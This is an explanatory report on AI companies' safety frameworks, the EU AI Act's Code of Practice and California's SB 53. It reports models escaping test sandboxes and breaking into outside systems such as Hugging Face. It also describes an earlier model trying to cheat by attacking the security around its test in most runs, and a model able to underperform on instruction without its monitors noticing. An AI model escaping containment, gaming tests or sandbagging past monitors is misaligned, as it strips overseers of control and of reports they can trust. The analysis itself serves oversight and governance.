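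Frameworks originally focused on public release, but developers now use their strongest models internally for months beforehand. The danger from unreleased models became obvious in 2026, when one that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required security controls during development for models at the High level. Since the incident, OpenAI has also monitored all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

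Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. The public may therefore learn of such a model only after employees have used it for weeks. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only for "high-risk" internal use, and only where the danger comes from automated research or from the model itself. To guard against an employee using a model to plan a cyberattack, it relies on ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions.

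### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's decisions about Astra, a model it assessed as Critical for cyberattacks, are the best public example of a framework in use. The company gave its first warning on 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also informed the US administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

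OpenAI later described its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

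OpenAI then had to compare these results with its written threshold, part of which refers to exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The results that the company described in detail came from browser software and an operating system. Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and a company in a hurry could have called the evidence incomplete and rated Astra High, like Sol. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which was somewhat to its own disadvantage.

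OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI had other layers of protection. Separate software screened conversations for abuse, the model refused more requests from suspicious accounts, and only a small group of testers initially had access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI concluded that these measures together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no figure for the remaining risk or for how much it would have accepted.

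OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack a system without being asked. Its staff took the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

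The framework allowed for a different outcome, because OpenAI's leaders could have interpreted the same results differently both when they compared them with the threshold and when they judged the safeguards.

### Why thresholds are hard to set

The thresholds are mostly qualitative. Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks refers to a model that gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, where uplift means help beyond what people could get without generative AI. Two experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether the uplift was sufficient. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

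Fixed test scores would be easier for outsiders to check, and METR found that xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, relied heavily on them. But a test can measure the wrong thing or quickly become obsolete, as ExploitBench did when Astra got a perfect score. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests kept changing, and because a fixed test might miss a new danger or indicate danger too early. Since then its staff have had to argue from all the available evidence that a model is safe enough, which is more flexible but means outsiders can no longer just compare a score with a limit.

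Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires interpretation even though it uses numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

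Anthropic's staff then asked whether it would count if AI greatly sped up research while other factors, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by as much, so that overall progress looked normal. In July 2026 the company decided that it would not, because the balance might continue and the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The decision is defensible, but it means AI could do most of the work of AI research without crossing that part of the threshold.

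Tests are also better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. A model that can't exploit a simple, well-known flaw in a laboratory almost certainly can't break into a well-defended bank. But a model that passes the laboratory test may still fail at the bank, where it would face live defenders and unfamiliar software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges this limit and describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment". As models improve, they pass more of the quick tests, and companies have to rely on slower and more debatable evidence from experts.

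Anthropic reached this point in February 2026. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the then-current threshold for automated research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that safety did not depend entirely on those assessments. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't show that they hadn't. Both responses seem better than waiting for proof, but a company that kept using them would soon be treating every model as above the threshold, which would then no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

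A low score is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on that ability, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A model may also hold back, which developers call sandbagging, and one that can tell when it is being tested could do so selectively. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without the monitors noticing. The monitors could therefore miss sandbagging if a future model had a reason to try it. The result doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

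Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them seriously undermine human control. Once a model reaches it, staff periodically assess the risk, including the risk from internal use. This is a reasonable precaution, but staff must test for the same abilities that would let a model deceive them, and that weakness is hard to avoid. As models become more capable, assessments will probably need to rely more on evidence from outside formal tests, such as records of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

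### Two frameworks at one company

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a framework. Anthropic says this document is meant to meet SB 53 and other regulations, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains its voluntary statement of what good practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The compliance framework sets out capability levels for each risk, the corresponding safeguards, and procedures for protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents.

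The legal document covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary one. According to Anthropic (2026), it deals with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. Someone who read only the better-known voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no framework for assessing cyberattacks. The voluntary policy is more ambitious in other ways, because it includes recommendations for the whole industry and conditional promises about competitors.

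OpenAI has made a similar division between its legal document and its *Preparedness Framework*. The legal document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of harm the framework addresses, and adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. Its upper two levels for cyberattacks closely resemble the framework's High and Critical thresholds.

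There are respectable reasons for having two documents. The law defines catastrophic risk by fixed numbers, while Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term for threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The company also wants to keep that policy focused on its most important measures instead of adding every legal obligation. And a developer may be more willing to try demanding promises if missing one doesn't break the law.

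The disadvantage is that promises in the voluntary document are easier to withdraw. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and published the changes each time. Its board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, without a regulator's agreement. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their safety practices as competition intensified. But that protection probably applies mainly to promises in a company's compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, such as the trust's right to request an outside review, therefore depends largely on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

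## What risk assessment does EU law require of the most capable models?

The EU AI Act requires much of what developers first promised in their safety frameworks. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks the models could pose in the EU. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware that runs them with adequate cybersecurity. The article sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

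The requirements apply to models with systemic risk, which Article 51 defines as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily judge capabilities before anyone has used a model, so the Act presumes that a model meets this definition if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

Larch is a hypothetical model, and all its figures here and below are invented. It has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations by multiplying parameters by tokens by six. That gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing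 the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that Larch is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it seems just as capable.

Computing power is easy to calculate in advance but a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained efficiently can outperform a large one trained inefficiently. Providers below the compute threshold still have lighter duties under Article 53, such as documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, most of which the EU has postponed.

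### A code that companies may sign

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Two of its chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, covers systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts who chaired the drafting, wrote it in consultation with companies, academics and campaign groups.

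Signing the Code is voluntary. Until official technical standards exist, a provider that signs may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Other providers must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Signing therefore saves a provider from designing its own method and persuading the Commission to accept it. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

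The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised other parts of the Code, particularly those on copyright, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that didn't sign must still obey Article 55, including its duty to assess risk, if they offer sufficiently powerful models in the EU, but they don't have to use the Code's methods.

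### Deciding what to look for

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework. This resembles a voluntary safety framework, but the Code prescribes much of its content. The signatory must explain and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, describe the safeguards for each level of danger, and set out who is responsible for what. It must explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, which gives the regulator some time to prepare.

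Larch's provider must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year after release, it must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. Large developers already had frameworks and have had to adapt them to the new requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

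During development, staff run quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. At a minimum, they must do a full assessment before release. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

To identify risks, staff list possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples ranging from major accidents to the concentration of power. Staff keep those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires, among other things, that the harm can spread at scale. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks:

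- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

This list probably helps to explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal documents cover more risks than their voluntary frameworks do.

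Staff then write scenarios for each risk. For Larch, one cyberattack scenario might involve a criminal gang that is experienced in extortion but has little programming skill. The gang uses the model to break into a records system shared by hundreds of European hospitals, and locks the records until someone pays.

### Analysing the risk

Some of the evidence isn't about Larch. Staff might study past attacks on hospitals, interview security experts, and check what rival models can already do. They use what they learn to design the tests.

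The Code requires testers to at least match the skill and effort of the attackers in the scenario. If the gang could connect Larch to hacking tools and pay for thousands of attempts, the testers must do the same. They must also use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming, and they should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Many developers promised less in their voluntary frameworks.

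Suppose Larch completes 42 of 100 simulated attacks on well-defended networks. Staff next trace the path from this capability to the harm and estimate the harm's probability and severity, because the test result alone doesn't show how likely the hospital attack is. They might judge that 20 gangs a year would try the attack and that, if Larch had no safeguards, each would have a 1% chance of success. That makes 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years on average. If each successful attack did €1 billion of damage, the expected loss would be €200 million a year.

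The Code permits such calculations but doesn't require them. A provider may instead rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or use a grid that combines likelihood with impact. Verbal ratings are easier to defend when the evidence is thin, and they avoid false precision, but they hide assumptions. If the provider had reported only "moderate" for Larch, readers wouldn't know that it expects 20 gangs and couldn't ask why it doesn't expect 50.

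### Is the risk acceptable?

For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Larch's provider has set its second cyber tier at 50 completed attacks out of 100, so a score of 42 appears to be below that tier.

However, the provider must also include a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues give several reasons: the tests may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards. Larch's provider has chosen a margin of 10 points, so it treats any model that scores 40 or more as second-tier. Larch therefore counts as second-tier after all.

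Under the provider's framework, a second-tier model is acceptable only if the expected number of successful attacks is below 0.03 a year. Staff estimate that filtering harmful requests would stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, leaving 0.04 a year. This is still above the limit, so the provider decides to give only vetted customers access to Larch's advanced hacking abilities. It estimates that vetting would prevent three-quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.01 a year.

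A signatory may develop a model, use it internally or release it only if it finds the risks acceptable. If a released model's risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. Some voluntary frameworks, by contrast, give no conditions for halting development.

### Safeguards and outside evaluators

Safeguards against misuse must withstand people trying to defeat them. A provider can filter requests, vet customers, remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or widen access gradually.

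The provider has to specify which attackers it intends to stop from stealing the model. These must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and a well-developed set of tools for cyberattacks. The provider must also guard against insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models. It should encrypt the model's weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, and run models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop them from reaching other systems. A model is exempt from the security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

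Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. They may not depend on the provider financially or be under its control. A provider can skip outside testing if it shows that the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or one released before the Code. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the AI Office held because the meaning of "qualified" was unsettled.

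Suppose Larch's evaluators find a trick that cuts the share of attacks the filters stop from 80% to 60%. The estimate doubles to 0.02 attacks a year (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25), still below the limit of 0.03, so the provider can release the model. But if staff had assumed 50 gangs instead of 20, the result would have been 0.05, and Larch would have failed. The decision here depends on a guess about how many gangs will want to attack hospitals next year, which evaluators can't measure the way they can measure how well a filter works.

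After release, the provider must give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators have a more secure role here than under the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they still can't block a release.

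### The Model Report

The provider records the whole assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report has to explain in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. For Larch, one such change might be a new way around the filters. The report also describes how the provider made the decision and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and it includes all the test results needed to understand the risks.

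For each relevant test, the provider includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection is useful because a provider that could pick its own samples might choose the five in which Larch failed most obviously.

The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version explains the reasons for going ahead. The provider decides whether its model is safe enough and can release it without waiting for approval. This avoids delaying products while officials read the report, but the AI Office may discover a weak argument only after millions of people have access to the model.

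The provider must update the report if something undermines its conclusion, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the provider is changing a model that is already on sale, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, nothing relevant has changed or a better model is due in less than a month.

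### Reporting serious incidents

If something goes badly wrong, the provider must send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the moment the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
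| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger reporting. If investigators told Larch's provider on a Monday that the gang had probably used Larch to break into the hospital system, the provider would have until Saturday to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The report would have to describe the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response so far. The provider would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

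The Code is more specific than the Act, which defines a serious incident to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. It is therefore debatable whether the definition covers an AI agent that breaks into a company without doing much damage. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the reporting duty.

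In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a distribution service for Ruby software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI did notify the EU about the break-in at Hugging Face, but Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

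### Who is responsible inside the company

Larch's provider profits from the model and also judges whether it is safe enough to sell. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore divides responsibility for risk among different people. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how companies should interpret this commitment. It analyses the wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. The report identifies the division of responsibilities as the part that most needs clarification and therefore concentrates on it.

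There are four roles:

- Risk owners manage the risks that their own work creates. At Larch's provider, the head of research might be one.
- Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners. In the Code's model arrangement, this person may not also run research or product development.
- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the whole process.
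- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives that committee assurance, meaning an informed opinion on whether the process works.

At Larch, the risk officer might ask the head of research why the team assumed 20 gangs, and the auditor might later check that staff ran the tests they reported. A company that adopts the model arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement, but companies can divide the work differently. The scheme resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett applied to AI companies, with the board committee added at the top.

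The Code also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that the company doesn't punish employees who report risks to the authorities. These requirements address a known weakness, because the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed often lacked authority and resources. But the Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto. If the chief executive wants to release Larch and the risk officer objects, the outcome depends on the company's own rules.

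### What the AI Office can do

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of models released before then generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

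The office can formally request information and documents, and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. It can then require the provider to correct a failing or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. A provider can also be fined for supplying inaccurate information or refusing access to a model.

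The office can draw on more than what companies choose to disclose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers, a reporting channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, and a panel of 60 independent scientists who support enforcement. This leaves open whether the office has enough staff of its own.

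Forcing a provider to withdraw a model may not achieve much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the provider could simply say it had shut down the offending model and was using another. He thinks the powers that could prevent the next incident matter more, and suggests that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

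### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the requests the first use of the new powers. The safety questions covered how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

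By then the EU had a more pressing problem, because Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models broke into the systems of three organisations during testing. Google reported a similar case in September. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and added that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

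OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing a Euronews report). In November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

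In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had announced no fine or recall over the incidents.

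An investigation would raise the question of whether the Act covers models that haven't been released, which its drafters may not have expected. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these break-ins happened during tests. The Commission told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On that view, a company that let a model escape could be at fault for assessing the danger badly, even if it never sold the model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and sees no consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models.

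The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since the break-in at Hugging Face did the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The Code also supports this reading, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should manage risks during development. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it probably can't create a duty that the Act excludes. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's courts may have to decide which reading is right.

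### Objections to the EU's approach

Many of the Code's requirements are vague. Safeguards must be "appropriate", evaluators must be "adequate" in number, and methods must be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Larch's provider could reasonably wonder whether it needs two outside evaluators or ten. The usual defence of this wording is that precise rules would soon be obsolete, and the Code is exact about things that don't change as models improve, such as reporting deadlines. Flexible wording seems unavoidable for the tests themselves, but it leaves providers to interpret their own duties until the AI Office publishes guidance or takes decisions that others can follow.

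Companies have also complained about the burden, and Google warned when it signed the Code that the EU's rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. The Safety and Security chapter's ten commitments, with annual reviews and six-monthly updates, require a lot of work, but they apply only to models with systemic risk, and a company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to assess it. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports, and providers needn't repeat assessments that are still valid. The burden would be harder to justify if falling costs brought many small developers above the threshold of 10^25 operations, though the Commission can change that threshold.

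A more serious objection is that providers set their own tiers, margins and limits. If Larch's provider had chosen a limit of 0.1 attacks a year instead of 0.03, the filters alone would have been enough, even with the weakness the evaluators found (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). The provider could then have released the model without vetting anyone. It must justify its choice to the AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning and test the model itself. A single official limit would be easier to enforce, but regulators have little evidence to base one on. Even so, it's odd that two companies could release equally dangerous models in the EU under different limits.

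The AI Office also relies on providers to describe their own models accurately. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked for the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that companies report. This seems reasonable, since a provider that understated Larch's training operations by three-quarters would bring the model below the threshold and might avoid the assessment.

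Companies fear that detailed reports could expose trade secrets, while outside researchers want to see more of them. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, except for anything that national security laws require the provider to remove. The Office has a legal duty to protect confidential information. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how Larch attacked the test networks would help the gang in the scenario. But the provider could publish its limit of 0.03 attacks a year and its assumption of 20 gangs without helping anyone attack a hospital.

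## What do California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules for the most capable models, but three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 came first. New York and Illinois followed its template, and their laws take effect in January 2027. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain dangers to the state. The framework doesn't need approval, and the law sets no level of risk at which developers must stop.

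### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. Larch, the hypothetical model from the EU example, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If its developer then spent another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply.

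Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it poorly reflects how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models, yet have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

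### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
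- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight probably excludes attacks that a criminal directs closely, because the criminal is a human supervising the model. Suppose the criminal gang in the Larch example locks the hospitals' records and 60 patients die. The attack would fit the definition if the gang gave Larch a target and left it to work alone, but probably not if a gang member directed it at every step. The EU's Code of Practice has no such condition for large-scale cyberattacks, and it also covers harmful manipulation, which isn't on California's list.

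The single-incident rule also leaves out harm spread across many smaller incidents. A thousand separate attacks that cost $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would come close to the threshold. SB 53 excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so developers have to decide for themselves whether a 1% chance counts.

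### The framework and the transparency report

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting the weights of unreleased models, and addressing the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

The law doesn't specify what developers' answers should be. Shortly before the final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that developers only had to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any.

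The framework matters mainly because the developer must comply with it. If Larch's developer writes that outside evaluators will get 20 working days with each model and then gives them five, it has broken the law. SB 53 therefore makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, and a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise "adequate time" instead. This incentive conflicts with the law's aim of improving transparency.

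The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still weaken a promise without permission, much as Google dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance. But California can penalise a company that breaks the old promise before replacing it, or that fails to publish its reasons for the change.

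Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

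Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. California doesn't routinely receive the full version, whereas the EU's AI Office gets a largely unredacted report.

### What developers must tell the state

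The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing.

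The public can't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Even so, they may be the most useful documents SB 53 requires, because they can cover models months before release. Their value depends on how much detail developers include, which the law doesn't specify.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

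- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

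Three of the four categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied Larch's weights, its developer would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office under the Code but might never have to tell California. The break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the last category. Lawyers could argue about whether the model deceived OpenAI or merely got past its security, and whether a test of hacking skills is "designed to elicit" deception.

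The state also protects employees who work on these risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. Ethics staff who work only on fairness would probably not qualify for these protections, though California's general whistleblower law might cover them.

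### Penalties, and what lawmakers removed

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is 0.0025% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% is 1,200 times as much. A series of violations could cost more, and a lawsuit would hurt the reputation of a company that markets itself as careful, but the fine alone would hardly influence a decision about a valuable model. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The start-up with $3 billion from investors would have to report incidents,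 but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

The bill was once stronger. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers made these changes, among others, to meet objections:

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
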